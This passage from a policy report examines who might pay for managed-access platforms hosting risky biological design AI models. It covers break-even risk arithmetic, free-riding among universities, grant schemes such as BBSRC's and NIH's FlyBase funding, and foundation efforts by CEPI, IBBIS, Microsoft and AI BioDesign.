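Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. That is plausible for a pandemic, since IFP puts the economic cost of COVID-19 in the trillions. The illustrative platform costs $2 million a year, so it pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 2 in a million ($2 million / $1 trillion).

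This leaves out the users' time. Suppose 5,000 people use the platform, including some approved in earlier years, and each loses ten hours a year to forms, training, queues and quotas. At $75 an hour, that costs $3.75 million, nearly twice as much as the platform. Adding this raises the total to $5.75 million and the threshold to 5.75 in a million.

| Loss from the catastrophe | Threshold, platform cost only | Threshold, including users' time |
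|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20 in a million | 57.5 in a million |
| $1 trillion | 2 in a million | 5.75 in a million |
| $10 trillion | 0.2 in a million | 0.575 in a million |

Convenience is therefore worth paying for. If Feldman and colleagues are right that friction would be minimal, and each user loses only two hours, the break-even threshold for a $1 trillion loss falls to 2.75 in a million. Hosting also saves time for biologists who would otherwise struggle to install a model. If the 5,000 users saved an average of about five hours and twenty minutes each, net of time spent on checks, the platform would cover its $2 million cost even if it prevented no attacks. It would be harder to justify if its restrictions delayed a vaccine by stopping someone from adapting a model.

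Expert forecasts make the threshold look low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against manipulation, and if DNA companies had to screen customers and orders.

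The combined safeguards thus lowered the estimated risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 8,500 in a million. A platform would need less than a thousandth of that reduction to reach the higher threshold of 5.75 in a million. But the experts were judging general-purpose language models rather than biological design tools, and the safeguards they considered covered whole industries. Their estimates also don't separate out the effect of access controls. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their outbreak estimates after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of language models.

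### Why nobody can yet measure the reduction

A platform that cut the yearly risk by 2 in a million would prevent one catastrophe every 500,000 years on average, so no record of attacks could show whether it was working. Surveys can't detect an effect that small either, since even a hundredth of a percentage point is 50 times larger.

Analysts can instead divide an attack into steps and estimate each one. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a six-parameter model, based on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. A simpler, invented example shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Suppose that each year there is a 100 in a million chance of a $1 trillion attack for which a biological design tool is essential. The platform hosts the tool the attacker wants in one case in five. In half of those cases the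 tool has no public substitute, and the platform's checks then stop half of the attackers.

The reduction is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 in a million. That justifies the $2 million but not the extra $3.75 million of lost time. If only one hosted tool in ten lacked a public substitute, instead of one in two, the reduction would be 1 in a million, which would not justify even the $2 million.

No one has good values for these inputs. Aharony notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards but may not show what the model enables someone to do. It is also unclear how far a model trained without viral sequences can generalise to viruses. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists say that biological data are uncertain and that laboratory work depends on know-how that is hard to measure. A powerful design tool may make little difference to someone who can't carry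 out the experiments.

Evaluators could already gather some of the evidence needed to judge a platform's value. They could compare a hosted model with its best public alternative on harmless stand-in tasks, hire people to seek access by posing as legitimate users, and time how long honest applicants wait. RAND is developing an observatory that will continually reassess tools as new ones appear, which would help a platform choose what to host. Until such results exist, the evidence supports a small platform for a few high-risk models with no public equivalent, and there is little reason to require a login for ordinary tools.

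## Why do universities and research grants underinvest in it?

A shared platform can go unfunded even when it is worth more than it costs. Each university that would use it is better off if someone else pays, and most of the security benefit goes to people outside those universities. Research funders could pay for it, but they mostly fund new science for a fixed period.

### The incentive to let others pay

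Suppose twenty universities would each gain $150,000 a year from the illustrative platform, mainly because their researchers would get working tools without installing them. If the universities split the platform's $2 million annual cost equally, each pays $100,000 and ends up $50,000 better off. But a university that pays nothing while the other nineteen pay does even better, because it saves $100,000 and still gets nearly all of the service.

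If the service shrinks in proportion to the budget, as assumed in the table below, each $100,000 payment provides $7,500 worth of service to every university, whether or not that university pays.

| Universities that pay | Platform budget | Value of service to each university | Net gain for a payer | Net gain for a non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2.0 million | $150,000 | $50,000 | – |
| 19 | $1.9 million | $142,500 | $42,500 | $142,500 |
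| 14 | $1.4 million | $105,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| 13 | $1.3 million | $97,500 | −$2,500 | $97,500 |
| 1 | $0.1 million | $7,500 | −$92,500 | $7,500 |

A university that stops paying saves $100,000 and loses $7,500 of service, whatever the others do. Once seven have stopped, the remaining thirteen pay more than they get back. If all twenty stop paying for this reason, there is no platform, and each university forgoes a gain of $50,000 a year. Economists call enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the cost to others free-riding.

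The incentive changes if the platform can't open without the full $2 million. Every university's payment is then needed, so each can safely promise to pay if the other nineteen do. Such a pledge might get a platform started, but it is less useful later, because a running platform can usually keep operating without one university's payment. The illustrative budget has about $140,000 of slack, so the first university to stop paying might lose no service.

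In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups are especially bad at paying for things they share, since no single payment makes a noticeable difference. A group can still succeed if someone compels its members to pay, or if those who pay get something that others don't. It can also succeed if one member gains enough to cover the whole cost, but none of the twenty universities gains close to $2 million.

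*The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, published by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954, provides the standard test of whether a group should buy a shared good. The test is whether one more unit's total value to everyone who benefits exceeds its cost. Here, another $100,000 of platform is worth $7,500 to each of 20 universities, or $150,000 in total, so the group should buy it. A single university should not buy it alone, because it would spend $100,000 for a benefit of $7,500. Samuelson also pointed out that people have a reason to understate how much they want such a good. If a platform based each university's fee on what the university said access was worth, universities would probably understate the value.

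### Hosting is a club good, and safety is a public good

The platform provides both hosting and a lower risk that somebody misuses the tools, but the twenty-university example treats these as one product.

Hosting is a club good, a shared service that can exclude people who do not pay. James Buchanan developed the theory in a 1965 article to cover goods between the purely private and Samuelson's purely public ones. Members of a swimming club, for example, share the cost of the pool and gain from each new member's fee until the pool gets too crowded. On a platform, crowding means queues for the processors. An extra user adds about $180 to the illustrative platform's costs, while the average cost per user is about $930, so such a club would gain from growing well beyond its first members.

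Lower misuse risk is a public good because it benefits people whether or not they pay for it. In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan called the textbook definition of a pure public good highly restrictive, since it requires that the good be equally available to everyone and that serving extra consumers cost nothing. Protection from a pandemic comes unusually close to meeting that definition. Nobody can limit it to the staff of the universities that paid, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others.

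A university receives only a tiny share of that protection. In the previous section's hypothetical attack, the platform cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 5 in a million, which is worth $5 million a year. If that benefit is spread evenly over 8 billion people, a university with 30,000 students and staff receives about $19 a year. The university might pay $100,000 for the hosting, but it has almost no financial reason to pay for the safeguards.

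Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) adds that the incentive depends on how individual contributions combine. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall, and everyone floods if the lowest stretch fails. Hosts of interchangeable models face a similar problem, because an attacker will choose the one with the weakest checks. A careful university achieves little by spending more while another stays careless. Free-riding is less tempting in Hirshleifer's example than in the table, since a resident who neglects the wall is flooded too. But a university that hosts carelessly bears only a tiny part of the harm from an attack. If only one host has a dangerous model, its checks matter most, and the other hosts can't undo them.

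### What fees can recover

Even for hosting alone, fees work poorly. A fee of $180 would cover the cost each user adds, but 2,000 users would then pay only $360,000 of the $1.9 million. A fee of $930 would cover the full cost but turn away a doctoral student for whom access is worth $500, even though serving that student costs only $180.

Part of the fee would also pay for safeguards that don't benefit the user paying it. If two of the six employees, all of the manual user checks and two-thirds of the money for legal work, security and audits are there for safety, the safeguards cost $750,000 a year, or $375 for each of the 2,000 users. A rival host without safeguards could charge $375 less. It would also spare each user the forms, training and queues, valued at $750 a year in the break-even calculation. An honest researcher would therefore save about $1,125 a year by moving to the rival.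 Someone planning an attack has a stronger reason to move, and developers may prefer a site that brings their tools more users.

Users can't move elsewhere if the platform has the only working copy of a tool. That would be true of the high-risk models for which a platform makes most sense, but those models will probably have few users. If 200 people had to cover the $750,000, each would pay $3,750 a year on top of hosting. It would be more practical to charge users for hosting and find someone else to pay for the safeguards.

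### What academic developers gain from open release

University groups that build design tools have their own reasons to avoid managed access. Rivera notes that academics often release models openly because their culture favours open science and they want many people to adopt them. Widely used tools attract citations, which help scientists get jobs and grants, but running a good system of user checks earns no citations.

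Developers have also warned that small academic groups may not have the facilities to control access to their models permanently. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) gave this warning in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*, their reply to a US government consultation on the safety of these models. They belong to Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that has been home to RFdiffusion and other protein-design tools. They added that compulsory controls might leave some models unavailable to anyone, and that outside support should be available if academic models do need access controls.

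A group that restricts its model may also damage its reputation. Curtis and colleagues surveyed the Rosetta community, and most respondents did not find developers' safety reasons for limiting access credible. Some researchers suspected a commercial motive, for example when Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations. A university group with nothing to sell might meet less suspicion. The respondents were volunteers recruited at a conference and then online, so they may not represent the whole field.

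Journals and readers add to the pressure. After the protest over AlphaFold 3's missing code, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months. If one of the world's richest companies responded to such pressure, a small laboratory probably would too. NTI argued at an April 2025 workshop that publishers should accept options between fully open and fully closed release. The National Academies published the slides as *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025).

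Short-term staffing makes the problem worse, because a platform needs the same engineers and reviewers year after year. A research grant typically employs a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher for a few years. That person builds the model, publishes the paper and leaves, often just as other laboratories begin to use the tool.

### A UK fund for biological resources

The *Bioinformatics and Biological Resources Fund (25BBR)* shows these problems in practice. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), part of the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), runs this grant competition to support databases, software and collections of biological materials that many researchers use. Applications for the 2025 round closed in November 2025, and projects could start from July 2026.

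BBSRC offered up to £7 million for the whole round. Each project could last up to five years and have a full cost of up to £2 million. BBSRC pays 80% of that (at most £1.6 million), and the applicant's institution pays the rest. The £7 million is enough for four awards of the maximum size.

At $1.30 to the pound, the illustrative platform costs about £1.5 million a year. Five years would cost £7.7 million, more than the budget for the entire funding round. A maximum award would keep the platform running for about sixteen months, or about two years if it had only three employees. Spread over five years, the award would provide £400,000 a year, about a quarter of what the platform needs. The host university would contribute £80,000 of that each year while researchers elsewhere used the platform for free, so the grant would reduce the free-rider problem but not remove it.

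The rules on access may be a bigger obstacle. BBSRC will not fund "resources that only provide institutional, or restricted access". The rule makes sense for databases, since it stops universities from using public money to build private collections. A platform that restricted access to its high-risk models might still qualify if it let anyone use its low-risk tools. But a small platform with only a few high-risk models, which is the kind that the evidence on misuse best supports, might well be ineligible.

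BBSRC funds "essential maintenance" of existing resources, but applicants who propose maintenance without further development must provide evidence that the resource doesn't need significant upgrades. Every applicant must also show that they have considered how the resource could continue in the long term without BBSRC support. These rules make it easier to justify a new feature than another year of reliable user checks.

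Applicants must submit up to ten letters demonstrating demand from the research community. Scientists can easily explain how hosting would help their work, but nobody can write a letter for the people whom the safeguards would protect from a pandemic, so the process is likely to undervalue the safeguards.

BBSRC also prefers resources with strong UK demand to international ones with relatively few UK users. Other national funders have similar reasons to favour their own scientists. A platform open to vaccine researchers everywhere could therefore be a poor fit for each national funder, even if it were good value for all the countries together.

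Still, the fund's entire purpose is to support infrastructure. BBSRC particularly encourages technicians and software engineers to lead projects, so the people who maintain a resource can get some of the credit. The application form asks about dual-use applications and export controls, and an applicant could presumably include a security engineer among the project staff. The fund's main limitation is its size. UKRI's budget for 2026–27 is £9.2 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI's annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025). The fund's £7 million, which can be spread over five years, is less than 0.1% of that. This share overstates the neglect, because UKRI also pays for infrastructure in other ways.

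### American grants, and what happens when they stop

In the United States, fixed-term grants paid for FlyBase for more than thirty years, which is better evidence that grants can support a service of this size. One institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Human Genome Research Institute, had supported FlyBase through Harvard University since 1992, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. The NIH grant to FlyBase, worth $2.1 million in 2024, was due to run until January 2029, according to the award record, NIH's *FlyBase*.

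The government cancelled FlyBase's grant in May 2025, more than three and a half years early, when it withdrew over $2 billion from Harvard. Teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge were funded through the same grant, so they lost their funding too, according to FlyBase. FlyBase had also been collecting voluntary user fees for a few years, but The Transmitter found that these were frozen because FlyBase had reported them as supplemental income on the grant. A platform that collects fees would need to keep them in a separate account.

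FlyBase then asked its users for donations, which in effect tested whether they would free-ride. By late 2025 the American teams had raised about $150,000, or 7% of one year's grant. According to PLOS, about 4,000 laboratories use the database, so an equal share of the year's grant would have been about $530 per laboratory. The American donations averaged less than $40 per laboratory, including at least one large gift.

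Those figures somewhat overstate users' reluctance to give. European laboratories gave separately to the Cambridge team, and some researchers may have wanted to give but were not allowed to spend grant money on donations. FlyBase was working out an invoice system to solve that problem. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical-research foundation, and the University of Cambridge also provided emergency support, so institutions will sometimes pay once a service is about to fail.

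After NIH restored FlyBase's American funding in March 2026 but not its Cambridge funding, FlyBase (2026) asked fly laboratories for annual contributions to support the Cambridge curators. It warned that without this support the database would freeze and become steadily less useful. A frozen database still has some value, but a platform with nobody to check users or fix security holes would have to close or keep running unsafely.

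Other databases are in a similar position to FlyBase. The Global Biodata Coalition, an international group of research funders, has designated 52 databases as core resources for the life sciences. In 2025, its *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* reported that 32 of them received US federal money and estimated that this money was the main or a critical source of funding for 26. At a meeting of database managers, those from more than half of the resources represented reported harm from changes in US policy. The coalition's *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* adds that many heavily used databases depend on grants too short for them to plan staff and services. The coalition campaigns for stable funding, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but FlyBase's experience supports its account.

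Funders also withdrew support before 2025. *Funding Cuts Threaten Big Data* (Akst) reports that the US National Library of Medicine moved millions of dollars from infrastructure grants to informatics research in 2007, leaving at least five databases close to closure. In 2016 the National Human Genome Research Institute planned to cut its $17.6 million annual support for five databases by 30–40%. BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble* notes that this institute alone paid for all five, although scientists funded by other NIH institutes also used them. Funders can therefore free-ride on one another, as universities can.

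### How much of the evidence concerns design tools

The direct evidence about biological design tools is mostly testimony. Carter and Butchello, Curtis and colleagues, and Rivera all report that academic groups lack the money, staff or facilities for managed access. Their agreement carries some weight because they disagree about whether current tools need managed access. But many developers dislike access controls and so have a reason to stress the cost, and none of the three works measures what a sample of laboratories could afford.

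It is less clear that funders would neglect a shared platform if someone proposed one. There appears to be no public record of a funder rejecting a full proposal for safeguarded hosting, or of a high-risk tool losing its safeguards when a grant ended. The argument that funders would neglect a platform relies on the example of databases, which differ in several ways. A database that is free to everyone can't easily charge its users, but a platform could because its users already log in. Design tools also go out of date faster than genome records, so a platform could retire some tools instead of maintaining all of them for thirty years. However, few people would notice if a platform stopped reviewing its logs, whereas thousands of biologists notice when a database stops updating.

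Funders may also have held back because experts recommended other priorities. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), written after a meeting of protein designers and biosecurity specialists, makes recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders. Its priorities are better synthesis screening, assessment of the tools' risks and benefits, and regular discussion between scientists and policymakers. Shared hosting is not among them. A funder who followed that advice in 2025 wasn't necessarily underinvesting, especially since most tools probably need no checks.

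There is good evidence that an individual laboratory will not pay for managed access, and economics gives a sound reason to expect that a group of universities will pay too little. The claim that grant funders would also underinvest is plausible but rests mainly on analogy.

### Longer grants and a fixed share of research budgets

Longer grants would address the problem of fixed terms. In May 2025, the UK government's *Awarding ten-year R&D funding* set out when departments and public bodies may commit research money for about a decade. According to Times Higher Education's *Decade-long research budgets extended across Whitehall*, the government had already promised ten-year budgets to UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the guidance extended the option across government.

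Infrastructure is one of the criteria. Officials are to ask whether uncertain funding is preventing investment, and a platform that can't hire permanent security staff fits that description. They should review the funding at least two years before it runs out, so that a service doesn't suddenly lose its income.

A new platform might still struggle to qualify. The guidance suggests departments could require organisations to have existed for a minimum period, such as three years. It also recommends a cap on long-term commitments. In its example, a department with a £100 million research budget and a 10% cap could commit £10 million a year, and the illustrative platform would use about 15% of that. The money also isn't guaranteed for ten years, because agreements must let the government end the funding early even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. FlyBase's grant had years left when the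 US government cancelled it, so a longer term would not have protected the database.

*The missing link in FAIR data policy* (Farrell and Tosatto, 2026) proposes that funders reserve a small, stable share of research spending, such as 1%, for core data infrastructure. For UKRI, 1% would be £92 million a year, about sixty times the cost of the illustrative platform. Because the funder would set this money aside before awarding research grants, universities couldn't free-ride on one another, though countries still could. The proposal is about databases, so a funder would have to decide that hosted models also count as infrastructure.

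The Global Biodata Coalition has published nine principles for cooperation between funders across borders and a call to explore pooled funding. Its strategy for 2026–2030 includes pilots of different funding models, starting in 2026. The coalition lists too little investment in those pilots among the main risks to its plans.

### The Bio Funders Compact and safeguard costs

Funders could also require developers of risky tools to budget for protecting those tools. The closest existing agreement is the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI and CEPI launched in June 2024. According to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, signatories promise to review biosecurity and biosafety before they fund a project and to check afterwards that researchers follow good practice. They must also prepare an implementation plan, put someone in charge of the reviews and share what they learn with other funders.

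The Compact's first signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and NTI's page still listed only those three in August 2026. The large government agencies that fund much of the world's university biology had not signed, so the Compact probably covers few of the laboratories that build design tools.

The Compact's members have taken some steps. CEPI has since adopted its first biosecurity policy. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* (Shallcross and Hebbeler) describes the policy as the result of wide consultation. In September 2025 CEPI announced that it would work with Sentinel Bio to build safeguards into its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine (*GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, 2025). But both organisations already had biosecurity programmes or aims, so their actions don't show that the Compact can change what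 an ordinary research funder does.

NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) suggests that signatories "consider" setting aside a fraction of grant funds for biosafety and biosecurity, but it doesn't require anyone to pay for safeguards. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) goes further for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens by having reviewers check whether the institution has money and staff for biosecurity, or whether the proposal asks for them. If neither is true, the funder should consider offering support or declining the proposal.

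A similar question would suit a high-risk design tool, but the guidance doesn't yet cover such tools. It excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, for which NTI is preparing a separate framework. For projects without laboratory work, it refers funders to other guidelines for now.

If funders added a safeguard charge to grants, they would have to spread it widely. The illustrative platform costs $2 million a year, or $100,000 for each of its twenty tools. A laboratory that had to pay $100,000 from a grant of $500,000 a year would lose a fifth of its money, so it would have a strong reason to describe its tool as harmless. A 1% charge on $200 million of biological research grants would raise the same $2 million.

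The charge would also have to cover hosting after each grant ends. A laboratory that wanted five more years of hosting for its tool would need to set aside about $500,000 before its grant ended. A central charge removes this need, because money from new grants pays for hosting old tools. A funder can also make payment a condition of every award, which universities can't do. A laboratory could still avoid the charge by taking its money from a funder that doesn't impose one.

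## Can foundations and endowments pay?

A foundation that exists to prevent pandemics has much less reason to free-ride than a university does, because it would count the platform's whole safety benefit as a success, not just the tiny share that reaches its own staff. It could also act without waiting for other funders to adopt a common charge.

A foundation could give grants to an organisation that runs the platform, or build a platform itself. It could also provide an endowment, a sum whose investment income pays the platform's costs indefinitely. Donors have already tried each approach on similar work.

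### Project grants for a free screening tool

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss nonprofit launched in 2024, maintains Commec, open-source software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Companies in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted it. Like a platform's safeguards, Commec protects people who never pay for it, and IBBIS needs donors because it gives the software away.

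IBBIS's most important donors are Founders Pledge and Sentinel Bio. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth, chose IBBIS as one of its ten biggest bets. It provides core funding, which normally supports a whole organisation rather than one project, according to IBBIS's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*. Sentinel Bio has supplied most of the money IBBIS raised in the past year, through grants in July 2025 and May 2026. The first was worth up to $211,000, and IBBIS has not published the size of the second.

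In a 2026 appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, IBBIS said these recent grants pay for Commec's development and adoption only through small overheads, the part of a grant meant for general running costs. The rest mainly supports policy work, international standards and a consortium that IBBIS hosts, whose own funding runs out at the end of 2026. Four people work on Commec, some of them part-time. Before the appeal, nobody worked full-time on persuading companies to screen their orders.

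IBBIS first asked for $100,000 to employ one such person. It then raised the request because that would not cover travel or digital marketing, and said it could use up to $265,000. It received enough to make the hire. About two months after Manifund approved the project, IBBIS reported that the specialist was at work, but it was still looking for money to run the project for a full year.

A year is short for this job. IBBIS finds that a company takes a median of seven months to adopt Commec after first contact, so many of the companies the specialist approaches after the fifth month will not have adopted it by the end of the year. The gains are also small in absolute terms. IBBIS reported that the number of organisations considering, testing or using Commec grew by 21.43% in a quarter. That figure and the others in its update are consistent with a rise from 28 organisations to 34.

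An organisation appealing for money has a reason to emphasise what it lacks, and some of the core funding may go to Commec. But the appeal names the donor and the work that donor's grants don't cover, so it is more informative than a general complaint about underfunding. A platform could easily have the same problem. A donor might pay to design user checks, or to convene experts to discuss what they should be, and leave the people who carry them out to compete for overheads.

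The sums are also small. The full $211,000 would run the $2 million illustrative platform for less than six weeks.

### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI avoids the grantee's problem by building a platform for its own programme. It leads the Pandemic Preparedness Engine project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub, according to *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026). Hatchett is CEPI's chief executive, and Thomsen runs the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. The World Economic Forum hosts the project and launched it at Davos in January 2026.

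The engine is meant to help vaccine developers at every stage, from tracking an outbreak to preparing documents for regulators. AI agents would choose among specialised tools, run them and combine the results. CEPI's *AI projects* describes the projects that will supply the training data, including ones that rank viruses by pandemic potential, forecast new variants and predict a vaccine's side effects. Forecasting variants could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, so the engine will need safeguards.

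CEPI plans tiered managed access for both the engine's data and its tools. The same system will protect clinical records, human genome data and companies' confidential designs. This should make the biosecurity checks cheaper, because CEPI would need legal agreements with many of the users anyway. A platform that hosted only university tools would have fewer other reasons to pay for such agreements.

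CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria for access in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 stressed that judgements about who is trustworthy must depend on context. These aims partly conflict, since a fixed list of approved evidence tends to favour long-established institutions. CEPI has also engaged RAND to identify how someone might misuse the engine and to help prioritise safeguards.

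### What CEPI asks of its grantees

CEPI's influence extends beyond its own platform, because it can set conditions for the AI developers it funds. In a form dated February 2026, CEPI asks applicants to score their tool on four questions:

- how much it would help an expert cause harm, compared with existing tools
- how far it would lower the barrier for someone without expertise
- how independently of humans it operates
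- how its benefits compare with its risks

Applicants must also describe their safeguards. Anyone who plans to release a tool openly must justify that decision. This requirement reverses the usual practice in academic biology. CEPI can reject the project, ask for more information or approve it with extra oversight. If the risk is high or uncertain, CEPI may require an outside evaluation and, where necessary, managed access.

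Self-assessment is a weak check, since an applicant who wants the grant has a reason to choose low scores. CEPI's biosecurity and scientific staff review the answers, which helps. According to the form, CEPI may also pay for the resources needed to reduce a project's risks, which gives applicants less reason to understate them. But CEPI doesn't promise to pay, and the form doesn't specify an amount or period for hosting a tool after the project ends.

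### Who pays CEPI, and what the engine costs

CEPI gives money away as a foundation does, but it has to raise it first. It needs $3.6 billion for its 2027–2031 strategy. According to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, it started with $1.1 billion, made up of early pledges from Germany and money carried over from philanthropic backers such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome.

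Governments have provided much of the money announced since. CEPI (2026) reported pledges of $240 million in September from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, essentially all of it from Norway ($106 million) and the United Kingdom (up to $134 million). In May, the European Commission promised nearly €74 million for 2026 and 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission allocates nearly €74 million over two years*, 2026).

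The September pledges amount to about a tenth of the $2.5 billion that CEPI was seeking. The engine appears to have no public budget, so it's unclear how a shortfall would affect it. Five years of the illustrative platform would cost $10 million, or about 0.3% of the full strategy. CEPI could probably afford that even if it raised much less than it wants, but the engine is far more ambitious and will presumably cost more.

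CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes a planned network of computing centres, developed with governments and institutions, that would give researchers in different regions access to the engine. The project therefore depends on governments for part of its infrastructure as well as much of its funding.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the engine is open to outside users. Even when it is, it will not host every risky university model. A tool that predicts how a virus escapes immunity would fit CEPI's mission well, but one that designs gene-therapy viruses or industrial enzymes might not belong there, even if its developers have good reasons for wanting a host.

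### Foundation platforms without user checks

Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has a platform for AI models of cells. The couple's philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, first opened it to early users with a small collection of models. One of these, SubCell, analyses microscope images to show where proteins are located inside cells. Another, scVI, learned patterns of gene activity from 74 million cells. Each model came with a tutorial that biologists could run in a web browser and a page describing the model's purpose, training data and performance.

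The initiative selected models for biological relevance and ease of use, and described no checks on who used them. That was probably reasonable, because models of human cells seem unlikely to help someone build a pathogen. At launch, the platform was also closer to a catalogue than the hosted access a risky tool needs. Its tutorials ran on Google Colab, a general service for running code, and users could inspect the models and build on them.

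The Novo Nordisk Foundation is paying for another open service, the Global Pathogen Analysis Platform. Thomsen and Hatchett describe it as a free set of tools for analysing microbial genomes, aimed especially at poorer countries. Users will keep ownership and control of their data.

Both cases show that a rich foundation will pay for shared computing and software when it wants to speed up research. Adding safeguards to such a service could cost less than building a new platform. A foundation that already had the computers and engineers might need only the $750,000 a year that safeguards cost in the illustrative budget, although a service built for openness could need expensive changes before it could protect secret weights.

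### Microsoft's endowment for sensitive materials

The closest example of permanent funding for managed access comes from Microsoft. In October 2025, its researchers and their partners published a study of how AI-redesigned proteins can evade DNA screening. They withheld sensitive data and code that other scientists might need to repeat or extend the work, and arranged for IBBIS to control access to this material.

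Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the procedure. A researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the materials for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and an approved researcher signs an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS keeps the materials in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. IBBIS can declassify items as the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if it can't continue.

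Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and the running of the programme in perpetuity. The endowment is modelled on the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. Microsoft doesn't state the amount.

The plan for a successor matters because IBBIS is young and short of money for other work. The endowment can sustain the access programme but does not support Commec, so IBBIS can have permanent funding for one safeguard and still be appealing for money to pay a single salary on another.

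Sharing files with approved researchers is also far cheaper than hosting models, which adds the expense of processors, engineers and someone to monitor users after approval. As an invented example, suppose IBBIS received 100 requests a year and spent two hours reviewing each at $75 an hour. The reviews would cost $15,000, and another $25,000 for storage and legal advice would bring the total to $40,000 a year. A company might endow a scheme of that size in one gift.

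### How large an endowment a platform needs

An endowment pays out a small percentage of its value each year and reinvests any remaining income so that the fund keeps up with inflation. The endowment required is the annual cost divided by the payout rate. At a 4% payout, the illustrative platform, which costs $2 million a year, needs an endowment of $50 million, and the invented file-sharing programme needs one of $1 million.

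The table uses the earlier estimates for platforms with three and ten employees as the low and high cases.

| Annual cost (illustration) | Endowment at 3% payout | At 4% payout | At 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million, three employees | $43 million | $32.5 million | $26 million |
| $2 million, six employees | $67 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| $2.7 million, ten employees | $90 million | $67.5 million | $54 million |

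A higher payout rate means a smaller gift can provide the same income, but the fund is less likely to last. With inflation at 3%, a fund that pays out 4% must earn about 7% a year to keep its value. If it earns only 5%, it will lose about a third of its purchasing power in twenty years. A sudden fall in the markets would reduce the payout sooner. If the $50 million shrank by a fifth, the 4% payout would drop by $400,000 to $1.6 million, a loss equal to the cost of two of the platform's six employees. The trustees could base each payout on the fund's average value over several years, which would spread the cut but not prevent it.

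A permanent endowment may also be the wrong aim, because nobody knows whether hosting will still be a useful safeguard in thirty years. A donor could instead create a fund to be spent over ten years. If it earned 4% a year above inflation, it would need about $17 million to provide $2 million at the start of each year, a third of the size of the permanent endowment. The platform would have a decade to hire permanent staff and show whether its checks worked.

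### AI BioDesign's $95 million

Philanthropists do give sums of this size to biological design. In September 2026, the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center launched AI BioDesign, a programme with nearly $95 million in funding. The money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation set up in 2025 with the wealth of the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. One of the programme's two lead scientific directors is David Baker, whose Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3.

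The programme's models will propose new biological designs, laboratories will make and test them in large numbers, and the results will improve the next models. The Fund for Science and Technology's launch announcement, *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* (2026), says the partners will share models, data and laboratory methods openly. It does not mention biosecurity safeguards, risk assessment or funding for either.

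The partners may have plans that their press release didn't mention. Open release may also suit most of what they build, since their examples include cancer drugs and enzymes that break down plastic. But new laboratory data is one of the features that raise a tool's level in the NTI framework, and this programme exists to produce such data in bulk. Someone should therefore check each model before its release. Employing a full-time biosecurity specialist for a year at $200,000 would cost about 0.2% of the $95 million.

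If a few models did need protection, 2% of the programme's money would run the illustrative platform for about a year. The whole $95 million, invested as an endowment with a 4% payout, would produce $3.8 million a year, nearly enough for two such platforms. A lack of philanthropic money for this field therefore can't be the only reason safeguards are underfunded. Donors may find new science more attractive, or they may not have been asked.

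The Fund appears to have no outside obligation to pay for safeguards, and NTI doesn't list it among the signatories of the Bio Funders Compact.

### Speed and independence against a narrow base

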